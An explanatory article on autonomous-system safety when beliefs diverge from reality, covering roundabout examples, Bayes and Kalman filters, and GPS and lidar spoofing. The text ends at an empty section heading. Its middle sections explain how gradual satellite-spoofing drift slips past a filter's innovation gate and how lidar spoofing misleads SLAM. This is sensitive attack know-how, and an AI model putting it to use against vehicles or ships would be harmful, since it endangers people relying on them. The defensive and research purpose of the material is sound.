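# Unsafe actions caused by a gap between an autonomous system's beliefs and the real world

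## Real state, belief state and decision

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, spacecraft, some medical devices and software agents. Such a system chooses its actions based on its information about its surroundings, and that information can be wrong. The harm an action does depends on what is really there. For example, if a car drives on because its software wrongly registers a junction as empty, it could hit a cyclist there.

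Engineers who study this problem distinguish the actual state of the world at a given moment from what the system believed it to be. Their terms come from robotics and planning theory as much as from safety engineering, and are not always consistent.

### The cycle from sensing to acting

A common model of an autonomous system has four steps that repeat while the system runs: sense, understand, decide and act. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first two with a barometer. In the sensing step, the barometer measures air pressure. In the understanding step, the system uses the measurement to compute something more abstract, altitude, correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The measured and computed quantities together form the system's world model. The system then decides on a course of action that serves its purpose,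 and acts. The action changes the surroundings or the system itself, and the next round of sensing picks up the change.

If the pressure correction is out of date, the altitude will be wrong even when the barometer works perfectly. The software that decides whether to descend receives only that altitude, so it cannot check the value against the ground below. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of mathematical models of choice under uncertainty, explains that an action's effects can depend on anything in the actual state, but the agent can choose an action based only on what it observes now and remembers. The survey also notes that planning research traditionally assumed an agent that knows the starting state with certainty and predicts every effect and outside event perfectly. The problem cannot arise for such an agent, but real machines have neither certain knowledge nor perfect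 predictions.

### Real state, belief state and the forms a belief can take

The *real state* is what is true of the system's environment at the moment of a decision. The *belief state* is what the system takes to be true at that moment. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms. "Belief" here means the data that the deciding software works from, and implies nothing about a mind. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses "process model" for much the same thing, a controller's beliefs about the process it controls. A *gap* is any difference between the belief state and the real state.

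The simplest belief is a yes/no value, such as "obstacle in the path: no". But "no" can mean either that the system looked and found nothing or that it never looked. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by having their planned repair robots for a Moon base mark every proposition as true, false or undecided. They call the resulting knowledge state *sound* when every entry marked true or false agrees with the real state, regardless of how many entries are undecided.

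A belief can also be a point estimate, a single best number for a distance or a speed. The gap then has a size, but the size is a poor guide to the danger. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives an example. A car travels at 30 metres per second and a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking now at 3 metres per second squared or more (30² divided by twice 150). If the vehicle is at the roadside, the car does not need to brake hard. The two positions are five metres apart, so an error of about 3.3 percent of the distance changes whether the car must brake hard.

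Many robots hold a probability distribution over possible states instead of a single best guess. Thrun (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, describes a robot called Rhino working out where it is in an office building. At the start, every position is equally likely. After Rhino has moved a little, most of the probability lies in the corridor. It then gathers around two separate places that Rhino can't tell apart because the building is symmetric. The probability settles on one of them only when Rhino enters a room. A robot with a single best guess would have had to pick one of the two places earlier, and its belief would not have shown that it was uncertain.

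The belief state b gives each possible state s the probability that s is the current one, given the whole history of actions and observations. After an action a and a new observation o, the robot updates it by Bayes' rule. *Decision-Making-Based Path Planning for Autonomous UAVs* (2025), a survey on drones, gives the rule in this form, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one:

new b(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′, a) × Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

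The sum predicts the state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. As an example with invented figures, suppose a car looks once at a junction where nothing moves, starting with a 10 percent chance that a cyclist is there. Its detector reports 90 percent of real cyclists and wrongly reports one in 5 percent of looks at an empty road. If the detector reports nothing, the chance of a cyclist falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855), or about 1.2 percent. If it reports a cyclist, the chance rises to two thirds, and a yes/no belief could not record either of these probabilities.

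*A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* points out that such a belief keeps everything in the history that is useful for choosing an action, so the agent can decide from the belief alone. But even a belief that perfectly summarises the sensor readings can be wrong about the road, if the readings were misleading or the probabilities in the rule do not fit the place.

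Planning theorists often leave out probabilities and define a belief as the set of worlds that are still possible. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) uses this definition, and each observation removes the worlds that contradict it. This form suits logical proof, but it relies on the strong assumption, stated explicitly in the paper, that observations are always accurate. If an observation is wrong, it can remove the real world from the set.

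Newer systems learn how to represent their beliefs. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a learned world model encodes current observations and history as a set of numbers, called a latent state, which it uses to predict and plan. No single number in the latent state has to represent whether a cyclist is present, so an analyst may have to infer what the system believed.

### "Is there an object?" and "What do I do about it?"

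Safety analysis must distinguish between understanding and deciding. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) defines an *understanding point* as a step in a task at which the system must settle a question about its environment, such as whether there is an object in a vehicle's path. A *decision point* is a step at which the system must choose between actions, called its *options*, such as the possible responses to that object.

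Hawkins and colleagues admit that the line between understanding and decision is less obvious than it looks. In the York vocabulary, when a medical device classifies a patient's vital signs as stable, that is understanding, even though people readily say the device "decided" that the patient was stable. The decision is whether to increase the medication. Leaving the dose alone is also a decision, and it can harm the patient by delaying treatment.

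Decisions matter for safety because they can create hazards. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines an accident as an undesired event that results in a loss, such as injury, damage or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident under worst-case environmental conditions. The York researchers use a more specific unit, the *hazardous scenario*, which combines a task, a state of the environment and a decision, because the same decision may be safe in one environment and dangerous in another.

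Analysts must limit the environment they consider, or the list of scenarios would never end. The *operational domain model* (ODM) sets this limit by describing the conditions in which the system is meant to operate safely, such as road types, weather and the people it may meet. The car industry's near-equivalent is the "operational design domain". Hawkins and colleagues want the ODM of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area to list children and adults separately, because a model that contains only "people" can omit differences that affect safety. If the ODM leaves something out, the analysts may never ask whether the system can recognise it.

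### A car, a roundabout and a cyclist

Both York texts use the example of a UK roundabout, where entering vehicles give way to traffic from the right. The decision point is the entry, where the vehicle can either enter or stop and wait. The understanding question is whether a cyclist is on the roundabout to the vehicle's right. Osborne and colleagues leave out a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind because that person has no bearing on the decision. The cyclist may be present or absent, and the vehicle may believe either, so there are four combinations of reality and belief.

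| Cyclist really there? | Car believes a cyclist is there? | Name | If the car acts sensibly on its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True belief | It waits and the cyclist passes |
| Yes | No | **Miss** | It enters across the cyclist's path |
| No | Yes | **False alarm** | It stops for nobody, and a vehicle behind may run into it |
| No | No | True belief | It enters an empty roundabout |

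Failing to detect the cyclist is the more obvious danger, but a false alarm can also cause harm, because an unexpected stop can lead to a rear-end collision. Hawkins and colleagues rate this as less severe than hitting the cyclist. Osborne and colleagues call a false alarm ("absent but believed present") a false negative, whereas most other writers would call it a false positive.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* defines sensing errors by whether the system misjudges danger, rather than by whether it misjudges which objects are present. A "safety-critic miss" is a dangerous situation that the sensing system treats as harmless, and a "safety-critic ghost" is a harmless situation that it treats as dangerous. Failing to detect a cyclist who is riding away on the far side is therefore not a safety-critic miss, because the cyclist poses no danger. According to the paper,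 ghosts become dangerous when the car is moving fast, brakes hard for no reason and has another car behind it.

### Safe given the belief, safe given the world

The car did not detect the cyclist, so it believed the road was clear. Given that belief, it was right to enter the roundabout. A decision is *safe given the belief* if it would do no harm were the belief true, and *safe given the world* if it does no harm in the actual state of the world.

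Safety requirements concern the real world. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) expresses them as a set of real states that the system must never enter. For lane keeping, these are all the states in which the vehicle is half a lane's width or more from the centre of its lane. But most autonomous systems cannot obtain the real state directly. Huang and colleagues' robot has the same problem with actions it cannot undo. The conditions for such an action must hold in the real state, but the robot can check them only in its knowledge state.

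A false belief can also hide a bad decision. Suppose the car detects a cyclist who isn't there and enters the roundabout anyway. That decision is reckless given what the car believes, but the roundabout is empty, so nothing happens and no one files a report. The defect in the decision software then goes unnoticed until the car does the same thing with a real cyclist there.

When does safety on the belief carry over to the world? With a set of possible worlds there is a clean answer. If the real state is in the set, and the action is harmless in every member of the set, then the action is harmless. If the real state has dropped out of the set, nothing follows. Probabilities give no such guarantee. Take the invented figures again and let the car enter whenever the chance of a cyclist is below 2 percent. After a look with no detection it enters on a chance of 1.2 percent, and about one such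 entry in 87 meets a cyclist. The belief was not mistaken in any of them. The car accepted a risk, and whether 2 percent was a tolerable threshold is a question about the decision rule. (It was not.)

### Other causes of the same collision

A car that pulls out in front of a cyclist may have had a false belief, but the collision alone does not prove it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* lists sensing mistakes separately from software bugs and from hardware failures, such as a burst tyre on the motorway. A burst tyre can cause a crash even when all the car's beliefs are true. A false belief can also arise when nothing is broken. Osborne and colleagues mention an office robot that fails to detect a transparent door. Its sensor may be working as designed. Hardware failures and sensing mistakes overlap, since a dead camera can cause a system to miss an object.

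A wrong goal is a different problem from a wrong belief. McDermid and colleagues point out that designers can define the objectives of autonomous systems only partly or implicitly. A person who sets out to drive from York to London fills in the unstated details on the way. A car whose only stated goal is a short journey might detect the cyclist correctly and still squeeze in ahead, because that would serve its goal.

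A system can also make an unsafe decision when its beliefs are correct. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous insulin pump that keeps the infusion at its current rate even though its belief state registers a rise in the patient's blood sugar. A better glucose sensor would not help, because the pump's belief is already correct. McDermid and colleagues therefore analyse errors in the world model separately from decisions that would be undesirable even with a "perfect" one.

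Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's belief out of their definition of a hazardous scenario, writing that beliefs are only hypothesised causes. This is a sensible way to describe the danger, because the cyclist is in the same danger whatever the software believed. But the remedy depends on the cause, and the York method of Decision Safety Analysis lists the belief beside the real state for every option.

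### When nobody is there to notice

In a conventional system, a person understands the situation and decides what to do, or at least supervises. Osborne and colleagues stress that human operators use context and general knowledge to cope with situations no designer foresaw. They contrast this with narrow machine intelligence, but this contrast has weakened since 2022. Huang and colleagues report that foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) can work out causes of faults that nobody modelled in advance. These models may also act on unchecked assumptions.

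The stronger argument is that removing the operator can remove a check on the system's beliefs, however capable the machine is. Operators also hold false beliefs, but theirs rest partly on other evidence, such as the view through the windscreen. When the display shows an empty road and the driver sees a cyclist, the disagreement exposes the gap. Without the driver, the system may have only one account of the road, in which a false "no cyclist" entry looks the same as a true one.

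One way to manage the gap between a system's beliefs and the real world is to control the system's environment. London's Docklands Light Railway has run driverless trains for years and has a good safety record. McDermid and colleagues attribute this record to a well-defined environment, in which physical barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the trains. Public roads are not controlled in this way.

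A system can also ask a distant human, as some planners built on foundation models do when they are unsure. Huang and colleagues observe that at a lunar pole, an answer takes about five minutes and is available only while Earth is above the horizon. A bigger problem is that a system asks only about what it has marked as undecided, so a confident false entry prompts no question. In one of their test missions, the inventory lists a spare power module that turns out to be unserviceable. To guard against such errors, their software never copies the inventory into the robot's knowledge state. The planner may use the record as a working guess, but the robot has to check it before taking any action that it cannot undo.

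## How a system's belief comes to differ from the world

A system's false beliefs can come from an out-of-date inventory, its sensors, the software that interprets sensor readings, or the assumptions the system relies on between readings. As with the barometer's altitude, the software that chooses the action usually cannot check whether the resulting belief is correct.

Some gap always exists, because signals take time to reach a sensor, software takes time to process them, and every sensor has a finite resolution. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) therefore treats a gap as hazardous only if the system's model differs "significantly" from the real world. What counts as significant depends on the task. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which a position error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road,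 or 0.74 metres on a highway, may be enough to make a car leave its lane.

### Sensing limits and misclassification

Most autonomous vehicles rely mainly on cameras. Cameras perform poorly in low light and in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, and distances calculated from their images are most reliable at short range. Manufacturers add radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to compensate. Complete camera failure is now rare, according to Molloy and McDermid, but intermittent failures are less well controlled, and some analogue faults are difficult for software to identify while the vehicle is driving.

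Even a sensor that is working perfectly can't detect what is hidden behind something else. In one image of a level crossing, a pedestrian detector misses three partly hidden people, one behind another pedestrian and two behind trees. Molloy and McDermid say the vehicle's behaviour is arguably still safe, because the detector found the pedestrian most at risk. That seems right while this pedestrian is in the road. Once the pedestrian has crossed, the vehicle's safety depends on whether the detector has found the others.

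Software can also misread what the sensors do pick up. A Tesla's software classified the moon as an amber traffic light, and another Tesla's display showed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. Software that guides aircraft along taxiways marked the joins in the concrete as well as the painted centre lines. The false truck was probably harmless because it would disappear as the car drove on, but a car that slows for the moon could be hit from behind.

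Besides misses and false alarms, the software may detect an object too late, detect it in only some images, give it the wrong class, or get its direction of travel backwards. A wrong class can cause further errors because the software uses the class to predict where the object will go. At the time of a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, Uber's test software discarded an object's movement history every time it reclassified the object.

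The confidence score that comes with a classification is a weak safeguard. A neural network may classify an object as a pedestrian with 93 percent confidence, but Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures are usually not statistically robust. Networks also tend to be overconfident about things that were rare in their training data, the cases where a designer would most want low scores.

Later stages of processing can correct an error or make it worse. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors and traced how each error moves through the software. Tracking software, which follows an object from one image to the next, can keep following it through an occasional missed detection, so a false object that appears in most images can become an unbroken false track. Prediction software then extends the track into the future, so an error at medium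 range can become a forecast of an imminent collision and make the car brake.

### The Bayes filter and its assumptions

The update rule given earlier for probabilities is called a *Bayes filter*. Written out as two steps, it first predicts the new state and then corrects the prediction with the observation:

predict: b⁻(s′) = Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

correct: new b(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′) × b⁻(s′)

Each term relies on an assumption about the world, and the calculation can be free of mistakes while an assumption is false.

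| Term | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| b(s), the old belief | The map and earlier estimates are right | Roadworks have moved a lane |
| Pr(s′ \| s, a), the motion model | Actions have their usual effects and other objects move as expected | The wheels slip on ice |
| Pr(o \| s′), the sensor model | The sensor performs as it did in testing | Fog hides most cyclists |
| o, the observation | The reading is current and genuine | The data are late, or someone has falsified them |

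An outdated map can outweigh a correct sensor report. In the earlier junction example, the car enters only if it puts the chance of a cyclist below 2 percent, and a report from the detector raised that chance from 10 percent to two thirds. Now suppose an old map marks the road as closed to bicycles, so the software starts from 0.1 percent. The same report then raises the chance to only 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 1.8 percent, and the car enters even though it has detected the cyclist.

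A starting probability of exactly zero is worse. The correction step multiplies a state's existing probability, so no observation can raise it above zero. Only the prediction step can, and only if the motion model allows the system to reach that state from one with a positive probability.

Conditions outside the operational domain model (ODM) mostly affect the sensor model. Suppose the engineers measured the 90 percent detection rate in clear weather, but in fog the detector finds only 30 percent of cyclists. When the detector finds nothing, the car still calculates a 1.2 percent chance of a cyclist and enters. The real chance is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.855), or about 7.6 percent, so the car meets a cyclist on roughly one in 13 such entries. Nothing in the calculation shows that the fog has made it invalid, so a system needs a separate way to recognise that it has left its ODM.

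### Delay and the system's own actions

Delay can make a moving object's position in the world model wrong. If an object moves at 10 metres per second and the system last observed it half a second ago, a model that keeps the object at its last observed position is wrong by 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres, which is more than the length of most cars.

The prediction step can remove most of this error by moving the object forward at its last known speed. If a moped began to brake at 4 metres per second squared just after the last observation, it has covered 4.5 metres instead of 5, and the prediction is off by half a metre. But the prediction depends on an accurate velocity estimate. If the software has reversed the direction of travel, it moves the moped 5 metres the wrong way. A moped that kept a steady speed is then 10 metres from its believed position, twice the error of a system that made no prediction.

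A system also has to predict what its own actions will do. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that expects to brake at 6 metres per second squared calculates a stopping distance of 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 metres. On ice it may brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need about 56 metres. The car can therefore have an accurate belief about an obstacle and still hit it. For this reason, Molloy and McDermid include the system's own condition in the world model, such as whether the brakes are working.

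### How a filter can reject the truth

The *Kalman filter* is a form of Bayes filter that stores the belief as a best estimate and a variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Robots, aircraft and cars commonly use versions of it to combine position data. For a single quantity, let x⁻ be the predicted value and P⁻ its variance, and let z be the new measurement and R its variance. The filter calculates:

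innovation: ν = z − x⁻

innovation variance: S = P⁻ + R

gain: K = P⁻ / S

new estimate: x = x⁻ + K × ν

The *innovation* is the difference between a measurement and its prediction. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. If the uncertainty the filter calculates for its prediction, P⁻, is very small, K is close to zero and the measurement hardly changes the estimate.

Sensors sometimes produce badly wrong readings, such as when a satellite signal bounces off a building. Many designers therefore add a test, or *gate*, that discards any measurement whose innovation (its difference from the filter's prediction) exceeds a limit, often three times the expected spread √S. Such a gate discards only about 3 in 1,000 valid measurements if the filter's assumptions hold, but it can discard all of them if the assumptions fail.

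Suppose a delivery robot counts wheel turns to predict its position along a street and corrects the prediction with a satellite reading every second. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the satellite reading one of 0.4 metres, so √S is 0.5 metres and the gate extends 1.5 metres either side of the prediction. The wheels spin on a patch of ice and register 2 metres that the robot did not travel, so the robot believes it is at 100 metres when it is at 98. The next satellite reading is correct, at 98 metres, but the innovation of −2 metres falls outside the gate, so the filter discards the reading and keeps the false position.

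Without the gate, the gain of 0.36 would have moved the estimate to 99.28 metres at once, and later readings would have brought it closer to the true position. The gate delays this correction until it is wide enough to accept a true reading. It widens because each prediction without a correction adds uncertainty. If the variance grows by 0.01 square metres a second, and we ignore noise in the readings, the filter rejects twenty true readings before it accepts one. If the wheels also keep slipping by 10 centimetres a second, the gap between the estimate and the true position grows faster than the gate, and the filter never accepts a true reading again.

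Designers can widen the gate or restart the filter after several rejections, but both changes also make it easier for false readings to get through. The filter's only evidence is a large innovation, which is equally consistent with a bad measurement and a bad prediction.

### Combining sources that disagree

Adding another sensor does not always make a system's belief more accurate. *Sensor fusion* combines several sources into one estimate, normally giving more weight to the source with the smaller stated variance. If one sensor gives a wrong reading with a very small stated variance, the combined estimate will be close to that wrong reading. If two sensors with equal stated variance report positions for a parked van that are 2 metres apart, simple averaging places the van halfway between them, where neither sensor detected anything.

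Sensor fusion helps when the sources fail independently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who removes an object from the lidar data while the camera still detects it. They also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. Many published attack results may therefore overstate the danger to a vehicle with several sensors. However, researchers have built physical objects that mislead camera and lidar together, and have attacked lidar in ways that make its false data dominate the combined result.

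Sources that look independent may share an input. A vehicle can use satellite positioning to correct its lidar data for its own movement, so a false satellite position can also distort the lidar's picture of the road. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the published attack exploiting this dependence is practical, because the attacker would need the victim's lidar data. Even without an attacker, though, a satellite positioning error can affect both sensors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

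### False satellite positions

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS are an easy target because their signals are so weak. The signals start out about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and travel more than 20,000 kilometres (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). *Jamming* drowns out the signal, so the receiver cannot calculate a position. *Spoofing* replaces the signal with a counterfeit, so the receiver calculates a false position. Spoofing is generally worse for a system that acts on its beliefs, because a false position, unlike a missing one, may not show that something is wrong.

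Militaries cause much of the GPS interference to protect themselves against drones, but it also disrupts civilian traffic. On 28 February 2026, the day of the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran, it disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships in nearby waters, according to the shipping intelligence firm Windward. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026), which cites this figure, reports that navigation systems showed ships at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. By 7 March, Windward's count had passed 1,650 vessels, according to *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026). Lloyd's List Intelligence counted differently and logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels up to 3 March, most lasting three to four hours.

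An estimated 59 GPS-loss events occurred per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to data from the airline association IATA quoted in The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). These figures count lost signals, not false ones (spoofing). MiGFlug's *GPS Spoofing Up 193%* (2026) cites IATA for a 193 percent rise in spoofing and a 67 percent rise in jamming between 2023 and 2025. RTÉ reports the same two percentages but doesn't specify which applies to spoofing and which to jamming, so that breakdown is less certain than the overall increase.

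A false position can spread through an aircraft because many of its systems use GPS, including clocks and weather radar. Pilots have seen their position on the map move miles from the real flight path and have heard "pull up" warnings at safe altitudes. Some now switch off the terrain alarm. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that he feared crews would lose trust in the warnings. After many false alarms, a crew could disregard a true one.

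Accident figures so far do not show a disaster. IATA (2026) put the accident rate at 1.32 per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 the year before. Latvia's aviation authority, the CAA, received 694 reports of interference in 2025 and considers the disruptions no safety risk to aircraft there. These figures are reassuring about airliners, whose crews can turn to radar, inertial instruments and ground-based transmitters. They are much weaker evidence about a small autonomous vehicle that may have few of these alternatives and no crew.

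### False data that pass the innovation test

A gate, which is a simple plausibility test for new measurements, can catch crude interference. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe GPS interference on the night of 29 January 2026, as seven ships approached the Port of Long Beach. If interference made a ship's position jump far enough to imply a speed of 100 knots, a gate would reject the new position, because no cargo ship moves that fast.

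False readings can pass this test if the error grows gradually. Zhang and colleagues report that spoofing attacks often begin with small position errors and let them grow, which gets them past fusion based on Kalman filters. Each accepted reading moves the estimate a little during the correction step. The next prediction starts from that estimate, so the next false reading is again close to the prediction.

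This time the delivery robot meets no ice and its wheels are accurate, but its satellite readings drift by an extra 10 centimetres every second. Once the filter has settled, each reading lies less than half a metre from the prediction, well inside the gate, so the filter accepts it. After a minute, the filter has accepted sixty false readings and the believed position is more than 5 metres wrong.

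One defence against gradual GNSS spoofing is to add up small disagreements between sensors over time instead of testing each reading alone. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a detector that compares the distance implied by satellite positions with the distance implied by the vehicle's own motion sensors. It uses a neural network trained on how the difference develops. On one of the paper's datasets, the detector caught both labelled attack onsets within four sampling steps, but two onsets are very little evidence. A slipping wheel also produces a growing difference between the two distances, so this kind of detector has to learn to distinguish wheel slip from spoofing.

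A more careful attacker can keep the false track consistent with the vehicle's real movements and with the road network. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that such a track can evade filters that compare only distances and positions. The paper proposes comparing the manoeuvres implied by the satellite track with those seen by the vehicle's cameras. If the track implies a left turn, the cameras should show one. The satellite signal can't alter what the cameras record, but the software that interprets the images can misread a scene. The attack is also difficult to carry out, because the attacker often needs to know the vehicle's location, route and destination.

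Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that the Swedish maritime authority recommends ships use at least two independent ways of fixing their position, such as radar, visual landmarks and a compass. The same article describes a cargo captain who had no proper GPS signal for a whole day between Gdańsk and Gotland. His autopilot stopped working, so he steered by hand with a magnetic compass. This worked, but it was less precise and someone had to be at the wheel at all times.

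### False laser returns

Lidar builds a picture of its surroundings, called a point cloud, from the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker with a suitable laser can add false points or suppress real ones, causing false alarms or misses. Jamming can turn nearly the whole point cloud into noise. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), earlier work showed that existing countermeasures did not prevent serious failures such as missing pedestrians on the road. The paper presents a method for recovering the scene from the full waveform, the raw light signal that the sensor reduces to points. Most commercial lidars do not make this signal available.

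Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to earlier scans or to a map. Doing this while building the map is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Engineers had considered SLAM hard to mislead in places with many distinctive shapes, such as city streets. Nagata and colleagues tested this with a new attack on three SLAM programs, simulating an attacker at 100 places along each of three routes. They counted a position error of at least 3 metres as a success. The new attack succeeded in 87.2 percent of cases on average, compared with 22.8 percent for an older method. In indoor trials with real equipment, it succeeded almost every time.

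The indoor trials used a single model of lidar, and the attack depends on knowing the lidar's scan pattern. Newer sensors that vary the timing of their pulses, or mark each pulse so that the sensor can recognise it, should resist the attack better. However, some attacks counted as failures could still have been dangerous on a road, because the three-metre threshold for success is about ten times the 0.29-metre error that may take a car out of its lane.

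Nagata and colleagues also built a defence that uses ordinary motion sensors, which laser light can't affect. It compares the direction and speed derived from the lidar position with those from the motion sensors. When the two differ by more than a set threshold, the system discards the lidar position and navigates by the motion sensors alone, then restarts SLAM when the attack ends. In simulation, 4 percent of the detector's alarms were false (a precision of 0.96), and it missed 3 percent of the cases it should have caught (a recall of 0.97). The defence slowed the growth of position errors. Motion sensors can't permanently replace lidar, because their small errors add up over time, and the researchers found it hard to choose the best settings for a route they did not know in advance.

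### Measuring robustness to sensor attacks

Success rates cover only attacks that somebody has tried, while formal methods can be used to calculate how much safety a system could lose to any attack within a stated limit. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of a car that needs 40 metres to brake from 100 kilometres per hour and normally starts braking 60 metres from an obstacle. An attacker who can falsify the distance by 10 metres delays the braking until the car is 50 metres away. The car is still safe, but its margin shrinks from 20 metres to 10.

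Their method gives every measured quantity two variables, one for its physical value and one for its sensed value. Without an attack the two are equal. Under a *bounded sensor attack* the sensed value can be anything within a fixed offset of the physical one. The *forward safety* u of a system is the shortest distance between the states it can reach and the unsafe states. If u₁ is the forward safety under attack, the system's *forward robustness* is

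δ = u₁ / u

for a system with a positive margin to begin with. A value of 1 means that the attack costs no safety. A value between 0 and 1 means that the system remains safe with a smaller margin, and at zero or below nobody can guarantee safety any longer.

A cooling system illustrates the calculation. The temperature starts at 100 degrees and must not exceed 105. The controller reads the thermometer once a minute. If the reading is above 100 degrees, it turns on the cooling, and the temperature falls by half a degree a minute. Otherwise the cooling stays off and the temperature rises by one degree a minute. The highest temperature the system can reach is 101, so its margin is 4 degrees. If the thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.3 degrees, a real temperature of 100.3 can appear as 100. The cooling then stays off for another minute, and the temperature reaches 101.3. The margin falls to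 3.7 degrees, and the robustness is 3.7 / 4 = 0.925.

A second measure, *backward robustness*, uses the distance between the permitted starting states and those that could lead to danger. Like the first measure, it divides the value under attack by the normal value. For the cooling system, this distance is 5 degrees with or without the attack, so the ratio is 1. An attack can therefore appear harmless by this measure even when it appears harmful by the first.

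Xiang and colleagues also analysed a car approaching an obstacle. Its first controller accelerated whenever the car could still stop in time. This left no margin, so an error of 1 metre per second in the measured speed was enough to make it unsafe. They redesigned the acceleration rule to allow for an error of 2 metres per second and required the car to start with enough extra distance to cover that error. The new design guarantees at least 2 metres of clearance in normal operation. Under the same attack, it loses at most 1.5 metres of that clearance and remains safe.

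The ratio does not depend on units, so a braking system scores the same in feet as in metres. But it does not show the size of the margin: a system that keeps 3.7 of 4 degrees scores the same as one that keeps 0.37 of 0.4, though most engineers would prefer the first. The result covers accidental errors as well as attacks, because the mathematics holds whenever the error stays within the limit.

Choosing that limit is the difficult part. The proof needs a limit on the difference between a reading and the real world. The width of the innovation gate doesn't provide one, because the filter rejects readings that differ too much from its own prediction, not from the real world. The delivery robot's gate was at most 1.5 metres wide on either side, and the gradual drift still moved its believed position by more than 5 metres.

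## How the real state and the belief together make an action unsafe

Whether an action is safe depends on both the system's belief and the real state. The delivery robot's 5-metre position error could send it into traffic beside a busy road, but would do no harm in an empty square. The real state alone isn't enough to determine safety either, because a cyclist on a roundabout is in no danger from a car that waits.

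### Harmful and harmless combinations

A miss or a false alarm at the roundabout could cause a collision, but the danger in other combinations of belief and reality is less obvious. Osborne and colleagues, whose method tabulates every combination, give examples for a robot that delivers packages in a university building. In one scenario, the robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. Even if it correctly believes that the corner is there, continuing at full speed is unsafe because it may hit something.

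If the robot does not know about the corner but happens to take another route, it stays safe only by chance, and its next route may lead past the corner. Osborne and colleagues mark this kind of safe outcome as resting on an "erroneous understanding".

Many false beliefs are harmless because the right action would be the same if they were true. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of a sensing system that fails to recognise an object 50 metres off the side of the road, and argues that this should not count as a sensing failure because the car would have driven no differently if it had recognised the object. That is reasonable when working out the harm done on one drive, but it is poor advice for testers, because the same fault might later make the system miss an object on the road.

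The harm from missing an obstacle also depends on what the vehicle could have done if it had detected it. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, removed a stationary obstacle from the data available to a car travelling at 14 metres per second. One version of the car limited its braking to 4 metres per second squared for comfort, so it needed about 30 metres to stop. By their measure, the worst place for this car to miss an obstacle was 30 metres ahead. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it.

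Failing to detect an obstacle 20 metres away still makes the collision worse. The car hits the obstacle at 14 metres per second, compared with about 9 if it had detected the obstacle and started to brake after 5.5 metres.

### The expected-harm sum

To compare such cases, an analyst can add up the harm from every combination, weighted by how often it occurs:

expected harm = Σ P(s) × P(b | s) × P(a | b) × harm(s, a)

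The sum runs over all real states s, beliefs b and actions a.

P(s) is the chance that the system meets the real state s, such as a cyclist at a junction. It depends on where and when the system operates. A company can lower P(s) for this state without changing the software by moving its driverless shuttle to a road without cyclists.

P(b | s) is the chance that the system holds belief b when the real state is s, so it describes sensing and understanding. This factor is the miss rate when a cyclist is present but the system believes "no cyclist", and the false-alarm rate when no cyclist is present but the system believes "cyclist".

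P(a | b) is the probability that the system takes action a when it holds belief b. It is 0 or 1 if the system always takes the same action for a given belief. The real state does not appear in this factor because the software that chooses the action receives only the belief. If the car also has an emergency brake with its own radar, b must include the radar's data, or the formula will be wrong.

Finally, harm(s, a) is the average harm that action a does in real state s, calculated as the chance of an accident multiplied by its severity. The belief is not an input because the cyclist's injuries do not depend on what the car believed.

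Engineers can work on any of the four factors. The barriers along the Docklands Light Railway reduce P(s) for states in which a person is on the track. Better sensors improve P(b | s), a more cautious decision rule changes P(a | b), and a lower speed reduces harm(s, a).

### A junction in numbers

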